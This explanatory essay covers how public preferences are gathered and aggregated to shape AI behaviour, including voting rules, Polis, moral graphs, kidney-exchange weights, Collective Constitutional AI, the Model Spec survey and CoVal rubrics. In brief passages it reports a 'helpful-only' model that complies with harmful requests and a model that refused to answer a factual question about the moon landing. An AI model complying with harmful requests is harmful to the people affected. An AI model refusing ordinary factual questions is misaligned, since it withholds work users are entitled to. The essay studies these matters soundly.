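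Adaptive questionnaires have no basis for choosing questions until some people have answered. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* uses simulated answers as a starting point. If the simulated answers are wrong, the early questions will be less informative, but the opinions will still come from people.

Using simulations to decide how many participants to recruit is riskier. Even with interviews and survey answers, the simulations in Park and colleagues' study exaggerated the effects of five experiments by a median factor of 4.9. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who relied on an estimate inflated by that much would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

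Models can also supplement a real survey. In Bang and colleagues' tests, combining the models' estimates with answers from 100 people was as accurate as surveying 123 people. In a survey of 1,000 people, a similar addition would reduce the error by only about 1%.

The case is different when the simulated answer is supposed to settle what people want or accept. If the transplant network set its weights by using a model to predict what patients would agree to, no patient would have agreed to those weights, however accurate the predictions were. A surgeon who is certain that a patient will consent to an operation still has to ask, because the patient is entitled to say no.

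Asking a model to guess people's views on AI is also circular, because the model is the kind of system the questions are about. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than the people they imitated. A developer who asked the twins whether AI should screen job applicants would get a more permissive answer than the public would give.

*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) notes that an AI agent can answer a survey about shampoo fluently and at length without ever having used any. A model playing a dialysis patient likewise depends on what patients have already written. The less a group has written, the more the model has to guess and the fewer real answers there are to check its guesses against, with none at all for future people.

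## How are many people's answers combined?

Even a good sample of honest, consistent respondents will disagree. Suppose 100 people compare two policies for allocating kidneys. Sixty slightly prefer the policy that puts waiting time first, and value it 1 point more than the other. The other forty strongly prefer the policy that puts years of life gained first, and value it 3 points more.

- **Majority vote** chooses waiting time, by 60 to 40.
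- **Averaging utilities** chooses years gained, because (60 × 1 − 40 × 3) / 100 = −0.6, where a positive number would favour waiting time.
- **A proportional rule** gives each side its share, for example by allocating 60% of kidneys by waiting time and 40% by years gained.

### Why strengths of preference are hard to compare

Averaging makes sense only if a point means the same thing to everyone. If one of the majority's points were worth more than two of the minority's, waiting time would win after all.

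Pairwise comparisons can't settle this because they reveal only relative preferences (Salganik and Levy, 2012, *Wiki surveys*). The weights in a fitted utility function don't help either, because their overall size measures how consistently a person answers. Someone who cares deeply but wavers gets smaller weights than someone who calmly applies a rule, and so has less influence on the average.

Asking people to rate their feelings from 1 to 10 has other problems. Some people use the ends of the scale more freely than others, and anyone who knows how the ratings will count has a reason to exaggerate. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size would give people equal influence, but it would also treat someone who hardly cares about the issue the same as someone who cares deeply about it.

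### A voting system built from 1.3 million people

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses answers from the Moral Machine to build a system that could make ethical decisions for a self-driving car. The system works in four steps.

1. **Collect comparisons.** They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.
2. **Learn each person's preferences.** A program fits a utility function to each person's answers, with weights for 23 features, most of which count characters of a particular type. It allows for some random noise in the answers.
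3. **Merge the models.** The program averages the 1.3 million sets of weights into one.
4. **Decide.** When the car faces a dilemma, the program uses the merged model to work out how voters would rank the options, and applies a voting rule.

The last step seems to require a choice between voting rules, which often produce different winners. Suppose 40 people rank waiting time first, a mixed policy second and years gained third. Another 35 rank them in reverse, and 25 rank the mixed policy first, waiting time second and years gained third. Waiting time wins if only first choices count. Under the Borda count, which here gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, the mixed policy wins with 125 points to waiting time's 105.

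Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this problem doesn't arise under their model, because the option with the highest typical utility wins or ties for first place under all the common voting rules. The merged model describes an imaginary electorate in which everyone has the same typical utilities and differs only by random noise. If option A has a higher typical utility than option B, any ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. A voting rule therefore can't accept B and reject A if it treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option less likely to win because it moved up in someone's ranking. So the car only has to calculate one utility per option.

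Step 3 removes the voters' disagreement by merging their models, so the theorem does not show that real voters would agree. In the example with 100 people, the individual models predict that about 51% of votes would go to waiting time, since some of the lukewarm majority would vote the other way. The merged model has a single gap of 0.6 points in favour of years gained and predicts that 73% of votes would go to years gained. This model treats the two camps as one population with a mild preference that none of the 100 people holds. With no separate camps to treat differently, every voting rule gives the same answer.

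To find out how much merging mattered, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the merged model's choices on 3,000 test dilemmas with those of a Borda count over randomly sampled individual models. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. With two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so in those dilemmas the merged model rarely differed from the majority.

That is reassuring about the merging, but less so about the individual models, since 14 answers are very few for estimating 23 weights. In simulations with only ten features, models fitted to 30 answers per voter picked the correct group winner 84% of the time. A high match with the majority also doesn't show how often the outcome is the one a minority prefers.

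The researchers merged the models because a car has only a split second to decide. A kidney program has more time, so it could let every person's model vote on each case. So could a system with few voters, such as one that Noothigattu and colleagues describe for a food charity in Pittsburgh. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff took part, and many answered up to 100 comparisons. Their individual models predicted choices with roughly 90% accuracy. As a compromise for large populations, the researchers also suggest merging people's models into several typical models instead of one.

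### What averaging does to minorities

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied how often a minority gets its way under averaging when it disagrees with the majority. They used a simplified population of two groups, where everyone in a group has the same weights and the dilemmas vary evenly in every direction.

Each group's weights form an arrow, and the average is an arrow somewhere between the two. If θ is the angle between the groups' arrows and φ the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, the minority wins a share φ/θ of the disputed cases. For a minority that makes up a share p of the population,

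tan φ = p sin θ / (1 − p + p cos θ).

The table applies this formula to minorities of two sizes.

| How often the groups disagree | Cases won by a 40% minority | Cases won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 33% of all pairs | 39% | 18% |
| 50% of all pairs | 37% | 16% |
| 83% of all pairs | 26% | 6% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. This differs from the opening example, where averaging let the minority win, because Feffer and colleagues give both groups' weights the same overall size, so neither group counts as caring more.

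Averaging also rewards dishonesty. Suppose 60% of people care only about waiting time, with weights of 1 for waiting and 0 for years gained, and 40% care only about years gained, with weights of 0 and 1. If everyone answers honestly, the average weights are 0.6 and 0.4. But if the majority claims weights of 0.75 and −0.67, as though it preferred patients who would gain fewer years, the average becomes 0.45 and 0. This cancels out the minority's influence, so the majority wins every disputed case.

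Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. At any stable point, where neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. No stable point exists if the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed. With a 40% minority, this happens when the groups disagree on more than about 77% of pairs.

Such manipulation would be harder in a real survey, because people answer comparisons instead of stating weights, and they would need to know roughly how large the groups are and where the average lies. The risk is greater when a few organised interest groups take part and the stakes are high, as in a consultation about organ allocation.

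Taking the median of each weight instead of the average doesn't help the minority. If everyone in the majority gives the same weights, the median is the majority's view, even when everybody is honest. A rule called random dictatorship gives the minority more influence. For each kidney, the program would pick one respondent at random and follow that person's preferences, so a 40% minority would win 40% of disputes on average. Nobody would gain by lying, because a person's answers are used only when they alone decide the case.

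Random dictatorship leaves a serious decision to chance and ignores everyone except the person selected. The effects of chance would even out over thousands of kidneys, but two patients with identical claims could still be treated differently because the program had picked different respondents. The selected person might also hold a view that almost everyone else finds cruel. Averaging offers some protection against this. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an argument by Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views can cancel out individual moral mistakes. That is a good reason to average when people differ because some have made mistakes, but not when they have thought carefully and hold different values.

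### Surveys that respondents help to write

All these rules combine answers to questions that a designer has chosen. In the transplant network's exercise, the participant who asked about patients' own behaviour could only do so in a comment. A wiki survey would have let that participant add the idea for others to judge.

Salganik and Levy built a website for such surveys, called All Our Ideas. Respondents see two ideas, choose the better one or say they can't decide, and continue for as long as they like. They can also submit ideas, which enter the survey if the organiser approves them. The program more often shows pairs that have few votes, so that new ideas can catch up in votes.

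In 2010 the New York City Mayor's Office used the site to ask how to make the city greener. The office started with 25 ideas of its own. Over about four months, 1,436 people cast 31,893 votes and submitted 464 ideas, of which the office approved 244. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from respondents. One was to let ships plug into the electricity grid in port instead of running their engines, which involved both energy and freight, areas the office handled separately.

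Respondents' ideas had a lower mean score than the office's own, but there were many more of them and their quality varied more, so the best of them scored highest overall.

An idea's score is the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to a randomly chosen idea. A score of 50 could mean that everyone finds the idea middling, or that half of them love it and half hate it. An analyst could distinguish these cases using the underlying model, which estimates how much each respondent values each idea, but the published ranking doesn't show the difference. Like any ranking, it also can't show whether people approve of the top idea, and it covers only people who chose to take part.

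### Polis and agreement across groups

Polis, an online platform that governments have used for public consultations, is designed to find agreement between people who usually disagree. Participants see short statements one at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add their own statements. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map, with those who voted similarly close together, and divides them into two to five groups.

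It then looks for what its designers call group-informed consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defines this as a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. Suppose a kidney consultation has one group of 700 people and another of 300. In the larger group, 95% agree that patients who have waited longest should come first, but only 20% of the smaller group do. In both groups, 70% agree that patients should be told why a hospital declined a kidney for them. The statement about waiting has more support overall, at 72.5%, but the one about explanations has more group-informed consensus because most people in each group agree with it.

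This protects a minority from having its opponents' view reported as the consensus. But the minority has to be distinct enough for Polis to identify it as a group, and the grouping is less objective than it looks on the map. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that about three quarters reported two groups, the minimum the software normally allows. The software updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, their number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily more correct, so the number of groups in a report should not be read as a count of the factions in a society. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), for example, describes a report on AI regulation in Taiwan that found five opinion groups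 in a consultation with 104 online participants.

Missing votes are another problem. In conversations that kept accepting new statements, the median participant voted on 15% of those available. To draw the map, Polis replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that this attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. Grossi also notes that the grouping method can put people in a group whose centre is far from their views.

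The choice of statements favours agreement too. Under the formula Polis normally uses, a statement on which all ten voters agreed gets 121 times the priority of one on which all ten disagreed, if they are otherwise alike. After 30 votes, the ratio is 961. A software error stopped Polis from using this formula from March 2025 to July 2026. Organisers also have a large influence. They rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted in the conversations Gelauff could classify.

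Even real agreement may not be very useful. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) points out that the most widely approved statements can be among the less relevant. Almost everyone would agree that hospitals should treat patients fairly, but that doesn't help anyone choose between two patients.

Another option is to choose a set of statements that represents everyone, including people who disagree with each other. Grossi describes two ways to score such a set. The proportional score adds up points for each participant: 1 for the first statement in the set that they support, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. Suppose 60 people support only statements about waiting time, 40 support only statements about years gained, and the report has room for five statements. Ranking by popularity would fill all five places with statements about waiting time. With the proportional score, a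 second statement about waiting time adds 30 points, while the first about years gained adds 40. Adding the statement that scores the most points each time results in three statements about waiting time and two about years gained.

The diversity score counts the people who support at least one of the chosen statements. One statement for each side would then be enough, and the other three places could go to much smaller groups. Either set would show policymakers the conflict as well as what both sides accept, but policymakers would still have to resolve it. People may prefer this kind of summary. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat in which participants felt better represented by a summary based on social choice, the theory of collective decisions, than by the one from Polis.

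### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object to both averaging answers and searching for common ground. In their view, people often disagree because they have different situations in mind, and they can learn from one another. Averaging ignores those situations and prevents people from learning from one another. They also argue that statements with broad support tend to be vague, as in an exercise that used Polis to draft principles for an AI model.

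Their alternative is a moral graph, a network of values in which an arrow from one value to another means that people consider the second wiser in a particular context. They tested it with 500 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as how a Christian girl should decide whether to have an abortion.

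GPT-4 then asked participants what a chatbot should consider when replying. If they answered with a slogan, it asked what they had paid attention to when making similar choices. It turned their answers into a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to, which participants could edit until they were satisfied. The list matters because a word like "honesty" can mean matching one's claims to the evidence, taking care not to mislead a listener, or speaking from the heart.

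To link the cards, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Other participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. If a majority said yes, an arrow was added to the graph from the first value to the second. PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages, then identified the leading values. A value gets more credit for being judged wiser than a value that was itself judged wiser than others, so it can rank highly without many direct votes.

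Participants took a median of 15 minutes to complete the process, which produced 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. On questions about trust and representation, participants rated the process higher than comparable samples rated two Polis exercises. In the abortion case, the value that people with personal experience of the decision expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose to the top under PageRank as more votes came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph can be used to find expertise without anyone appointing experts, though the evidence is only one value on one topic.

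The votes are weaker evidence than they look, because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change seem like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. A designer could test this by giving half the participants a story with the change reversed. If both groups see a gain in wisdom, the votes reflect the storytelling. The high approval ratings also call for caution, because of choice blindness and because participants may find a personal conversation more respectful than a list of statements, however their answers are used.

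The choice of questions probably made agreement easier too. Participants considered how to advise someone, not whether abortion should be legal. Good advice can respect several values at once, whereas a decision about which of two patients gets a kidney must favor one of them. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that some conflicts have no balancing value that both sides would accept, and suggest voting or separate AI models for those cases.

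### Intensity, minorities and reasons

Each method preserves different information about the people who answered.

| Method | Strength of preference | Minorities | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Discarded | Lose every two-way dispute | Discarded |
| Averaged utilities | Kept, if people's scales are comparable | Can win if they care more, but otherwise get less than their share | Discarded |
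| Random dictatorship | Discarded | Win in proportion to their numbers | Discarded |
| Wiki survey | Mostly discarded, because the score counts wins | Can add ideas, but need others' votes | Kept only if someone writes them into an idea |
| Polis | Discarded | Can block a consensus if they form a group | Kept only if someone writes them into a statement |
| Moral graph | Discarded | Can rise if a majority finds their value wiser | Kept in the cards and stories |

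A decision between two patients needs a method that always gives an answer, so Polis and the moral graph aren't enough on their own. They are more useful earlier, for finding out which considerations belong in the model and why people care about them. To make the decision, a designer can keep each person's model and run several rules on the same cases. The choice of rule matters only where the rules disagree, as with the 60 and the 40. Someone then has to decide, without an answer from the survey, whether the number of people or the strength of their feelings should count for more.

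## How do the answers reach an AI system's behaviour?

Whichever rule combines the answers, developers still have to build the result into a system. This is technically easy for a program that ranks options by a formula, because the survey can supply the formula's numbers. A language model's behaviour comes from training rather than from such a formula, so developers have to turn people's answers into something they can train or test the model with, such as written principles or scoring criteria. Each extra step gives developers more room to reinterpret what people said.

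### Weights in a kidney exchange

Some patients know someone who would give them a kidney but is not a biological match. A kidney exchange lets these patients swap donors. If donor 1 matches patient 2 and donor 2 matches patient 1, both patients can have a transplant. Exchanges usually limit a swap to two, three or four patient-donor pairs, because the operations must all happen at once so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. There are still far too many combinations for a person to search, so a program searches them.

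Committees usually set the weights that give some patients priority in a kidney exchange. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, developed a way to set them from survey answers instead. They first asked 100 people to name four features of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. The most popular features were age (80 for, 10 against), health behaviours such as diet and drug use (53 for, 5 against) and general health (44 for, 9 against). The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total. Having dependents came fourth (18 for, 5 against), and the researchers left it out.

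The researchers then gave each of the three features two levels. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, before the diagnosis had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight types of patient and 28 pairs. Another 289 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk, compared the patients in all 28 pairs.

To turn the 8,092 answers into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, in which

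P(A chosen over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

This is the logistic rule in another form, with p equal to e^u. The researchers set the highest score to 1.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
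| 30, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores reflect how many people prefer one patient to another, not how strongly they prefer them. Suppose 90% of people choose Patient A over Patient B. Then p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) = 0.9, so A's score is nine times B's, and a program that maximised the total score would treat one patient like A in preference to eight like B. But those 90% may favour A only very slightly. If everyone would give the kidney to whichever patient stood to live a month longer, the choice rate would be 100% and the ratio of the scores would be infinite, even though everyone thought the difference was small. Freedman and colleagues make the same point about their top two patients, whose scores differ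 by a factor of more than four. Their participants had also never compared different numbers of patients, such as two of one type against three of another.

The researchers therefore used the scores only to break ties.

1. The program ignores the scores and finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney.
2. Among the sets of swaps that treat that many patients, it picks the one with the highest total score.

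The public's preferences can then never reduce the number of patients matched in a given round. The size of the scores can still matter in the second step. Suppose one set of swaps treats the top-scoring patient and the bottom-scoring one, for a total of 1.003, and another treats two patients of the second type, for a total of 0.472. The program picks the first set. If the scores instead fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, in the same order, the totals would be 1.993 and 1.998, and it would pick the second. Freedman and colleagues tried equal steps in a simulation and found that each type of patient got a match about as often as before. Cases like this must therefore be rare or cancel out, and what mattered was the order of the patients.

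Introducing the scores at all made a large difference to which patients were matched. In 20 simulations of five years each, a program without the scores matched about 62% of every type of patient. With them, the overall rate stayed the same, but the program matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match, such as those with a type O patient, because the program can usually find a kidney for an easily matched patient whatever the score. A heavy drinker with type O blood would therefore lose much more from the public's disapproval of drinking than one with type AB, although nobody had asked participants about blood types.

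In this study the researchers could overrule the public. They decided which features were popular enough to include, and they put the number of transplants ahead of any preference. They also advise against using their scores in a real exchange without involving patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. The study tested the scores in a simulation, not on real patients. The simulation is still informative because the program applies its weights exactly, but developers of language models can't count on their models to apply preferences so exactly.

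### A constitution written by the public

Constitutional AI is a training method from Anthropic that uses a written list of principles, called a constitution. A model writes two responses to a prompt, and a model then judges which better fits one of the principles. Training on many such judgements makes the model write more responses of the preferred kind. Anthropic had compiled its own constitution from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) replaced it with one drawn from the American public. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology.

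The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI because a pilot that included them had produced poor data. Participants used a version of Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own statements after 30 votes. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

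Getting from these votes to a constitution took four steps.

1. **Moderation.** The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275. They also rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", because a principle could not give the model any means of reporting. That reason would be weaker for a current model that can send emails and use websites.
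2. **Selection.** Polis had divided the participants into two opinion groups. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.72. The cut-off was 0.723, so that statement would just have missed.
3. **Merging.** Three people independently combined statements that expressed the same idea, then settled their differences by discussion.
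4. **Rewording.** "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", because the training method needs instructions for choosing between responses.

The researchers, not the public, decided how many ideas to keep. They kept the public's 95 most widely supported ideas because Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas and they wanted the two documents to be comparable. A shorter list would have had broader support and fewer contested principles.

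The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. It also mostly described what the model should do, whereas Anthropic's focused more on what the model should avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same, including the random seeds.

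| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge questions | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social stereotypes | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased in all nine categories |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every ideological group | 2 to 3 points higher |
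| Helpfulness, as judged by people (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as judged by people (Elo score) | 0 | 22 |

An Elo score comes from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of the time, so people barely noticed a difference in harmlessness, and the difference in helpfulness could have been chance. (The paper's text calls the last measure harmlessness, but its results table calls it harmfulness, which leaves some doubt about which model did better.)

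The model trained on the public's principles reflected the public's political opinions less well. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the principles about impartiality. It was more willing to answer questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the evidence shows the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

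Only the constitution differed between the two models, so it must have caused the differences in their behaviour. But the constitutions differed in repetition as well as values. Anthropic's repeats the word "harmless" six times, while the researchers removed repetition from the public's. That alone might make one model slightly more cautious than the other. Training a third model on Anthropic's constitution with the repetition removed would help to separate the effect of the public's values from the effect of the researchers' editing.

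More importantly, nobody measured how well either model followed its constitution. When the researchers presented a principle that appeared only in the public constitution, the model trained on that constitution tended to agree with it, but a model can agree with a principle without following it. Separately hired raters compared the models, so the study can't show whether the participants would have recognised their wishes in the result. Participants also didn't say what should happen when two principles conflict, so the model has to find its own balance when, for example, the friendliest response is not the most honest one.

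The public chose the source material for the constitution, but the researchers could overrule those choices through moderation, the cut-off and the wording. Huang and colleagues do not describe any obligation for Anthropic to use the public constitution in its products.

### Revising a model specification

The Model Spec is a long document in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. Each rule has a level of authority. Neither users nor outside developers can override a "root" rule, such as the one against giving detailed instructions for making weapons, but a model can depart from a "guideline" about style if the context suggests that a user wants something else.

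OpenAI first consulted the public on its Model Spec through pilot studies with around 1,000 people. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, these studies led to some changes in the version it was then publishing. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a more systematic survey of about 1,000 people who could read English, drawn from 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States.

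Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. To compare their rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the document. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

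The 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the document. A different model might read it differently, because a rule such as fulfilling requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" can be interpreted in many ways. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had also trained on data about human preferences, so it may sometimes have picked the response people liked without relying on the Model Spec. Comparing its rankings with those of the same model without the document would show how much of the agreement came from the document.

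OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements between participants and the ranker into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model studied the disagreements and drafted changes. The ranker then applied each draft, and OpenAI kept the drafts that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or didn't address each change.

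The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, inferring from one conversation, for example, that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the researcher's method is slow, and OpenAI expects it to work less well as surveys grow. The automated method scores its own drafts by the ranker's interpretation, so a change can score well by suiting the ranker even if people reading the new text would understand it differently.

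The proposals then went through internal review. Two summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give the same outcomes for the main proposals.

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a general audience | Adopted | The rule already allowed persuasive political content in general |
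| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already favoured it, but wanted more work on safeguards |

The adopted change was modest. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content". Under the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model may write political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic and whichever politician or party it concerns. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a particular person or group. The October version still bars erotica in most contexts, with a note that OpenAI is exploring how to permit it. It also includes an example of a model criticising "conversion therapy" and guidance on indirect signs of suicidal intent. Both fit what the survey found,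 though OpenAI may have had other reasons for including them.

OpenAI has kept this refusal in its *Political campaigning restrictions*, which prohibit using its models to produce individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them first. OpenAI argues that participants judged one response at a time and had no reason to consider what would happen if millions of people received messages tailored to their fears. This is a fair criticism of the survey, because someone can reasonably think that a chatbot should help one user write one letter to a neighbour and still oppose a system that writes such letters to every voter. As with age in the Moral Machine, only a direct question about the policy could show whether participants would have agreed with OpenAI's decision.

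OpenAI can overrule the public at every stage, and it said in advance that it would be less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level ("root") rules, which include the rule on targeted political content. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, but staff across several departments give final approval. The survey's participants neither saw nor approved the final wording, and OpenAI concedes that it may therefore have misread what they meant.

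Changing the document doesn't immediately change the models, either. OpenAI tries to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and training can fail to produce the intended behaviour. In March 2026 it released test scenarios that measure how well its models comply with the Model Spec, and reported that compliance had improved broadly from older models to newer ones. These tests cover the whole document, so finding out what the survey changed would require comparing models from before and after the revision on the prompts where participants had disagreed with the old rules.

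In the same account, OpenAI says it is investing in public consultation, but it reports no further survey on revising the Model Spec. It did go back to many of the participants for a different purpose.

### Scoring responses against a rubric

Participants in OpenAI's survey ranked responses and also rated criteria for what a good response should do or avoid. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these ratings into rubrics. Unlike a ranking alone, a rubric can show why someone preferred a response, for instance because it cited evidence or avoided taking sides.

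Software generated most of the starting material. A language model wrote the prompts, based on parts of the Model Spec that people might see differently. For each prompt, a model described several views of the ideal answer and then wrote responses to suit them. Participants ranked four of these responses. They then saw six ready-made criteria and rated each from −10 (the response should definitely avoid this) to +10 (it should definitely do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw.

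Language models filtered out unclear and irrelevant material, leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt. Some of the criteria conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants supported both a criterion against adding moral or religious commentary and one in favour of explaining the Islamic context.

The full version of CoVal keeps all these criteria. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four per prompt, chosen because they are highly rated and compatible with each other. A language model helped merge and select them, and people reviewed its work. The shorter version is easier to use, but it removes much of the disagreement. Hitzig and colleagues note that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

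In the full version, each criterion that a response satisfies adds

average rating × ⁴√(number of people who rated it).

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of +6, a response that satisfies it gets 6 × ⁴√16 = 6 × 2 = 12 points. If one participant writes a criterion and rates it +10, satisfying it adds 10 × 1 = 10 points. If 16 people give a third criterion an average of −5, a response that does what it describes loses 10 points.

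The program adds up the points and divides by the highest possible total, which here is 12 + 10 = 22. A response that satisfies only the first criterion scores 12/22 ≈ 0.55. If it also does what the third criterion describes, it scores 2/22 ≈ 0.09. In CoVal-core, the score is the share of criteria that the response satisfies.

The fourth root gives one person's idea a lot of influence. Each prompt had about 17 participants on average, and the fourth root of 17 is about 2, so a criterion that all of them rated counts only twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. Participants who write a criterion probably care about it, so they may rate it higher than other people would. The weighting therefore helps minority concerns that the ready-made list missed, but also eccentric ones, since nobody else had a chance to disagree.

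Averaging can hide open disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion +10 and eight rate it −10, the average is zero, so the criterion has no effect on the score. Only the published ratings show the conflict.

### How well do the scores predict people's choices?

To test the rubrics on new responses, Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new ones. They used 140 of the prompts. For each, participants ranked three responses: the original favourite, a version rewritten to satisfy more criteria from the rubric, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful.

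When participants preferred one of two responses, CoVal scores correctly predicted which one just over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. New participants' choices were about as predictable as those of the people who had helped to write the rubrics. The scores matched the crowd's overall ordering much better, with 75% of pairs in the same order for the full rubrics and 76% for CoVal-core.

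The first figure is lower because disagreement between people puts a ceiling on prediction, just as one person's inconsistent answers do. If 70% of participants prefer response A to response B, even a perfect rubric can be right for only 70% of them, because it gives each response a single score for everyone. If the rubric picks the majority's favourite in 75% of such pairs, it predicts individual choices correctly in

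0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

of cases. So if opinion typically splits about 70 to 30, the two results fit together. The 70–30 split is only an illustration, and the researchers calculated their two figures in slightly different ways. But it shows why a better rubric could raise the first figure only so far. To go further, the program would need to know something about the individual, at which point it would no longer produce one score for everyone.

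The 75% figure may still overstate how well the rubrics work. On the four original responses to each prompt, the full rubrics matched the crowd's order in only 61% of pairs and CoVal-core in 58%, even though the people who ranked those responses had also supplied the ratings. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two results directly because the responses differed, but that difference may explain the gap. The original responses represented opposing views, while the three later ones were all versions of the crowd's favourite. Rubrics may work better for identifying an improved version of a popular answer than for choosing between opposing views.

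### Measuring a model or training it

OpenAI used CoVal to compare five versions of GPT-5. All five scored well above 50%, and the versions that reason before answering scored higher than the corresponding chat versions. A "helpful-only" model, which more often complies with harmful requests, scored lowest.

Because a score consists of separate criteria, anyone can look up what lowered it. In one prompt, a parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The chat version of GPT-5 met two of the four core criteria. It lost points for not encouraging the parent to express unconditional love, and for not providing a short script and at least three ways to start the conversation. It did meet a criterion to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would insist on that, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs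 might think the chatbot was contradicting the family's values. A developer can remove the criterion and see whether the models' ranking changes, which is not possible with a score based only on which response people preferred.

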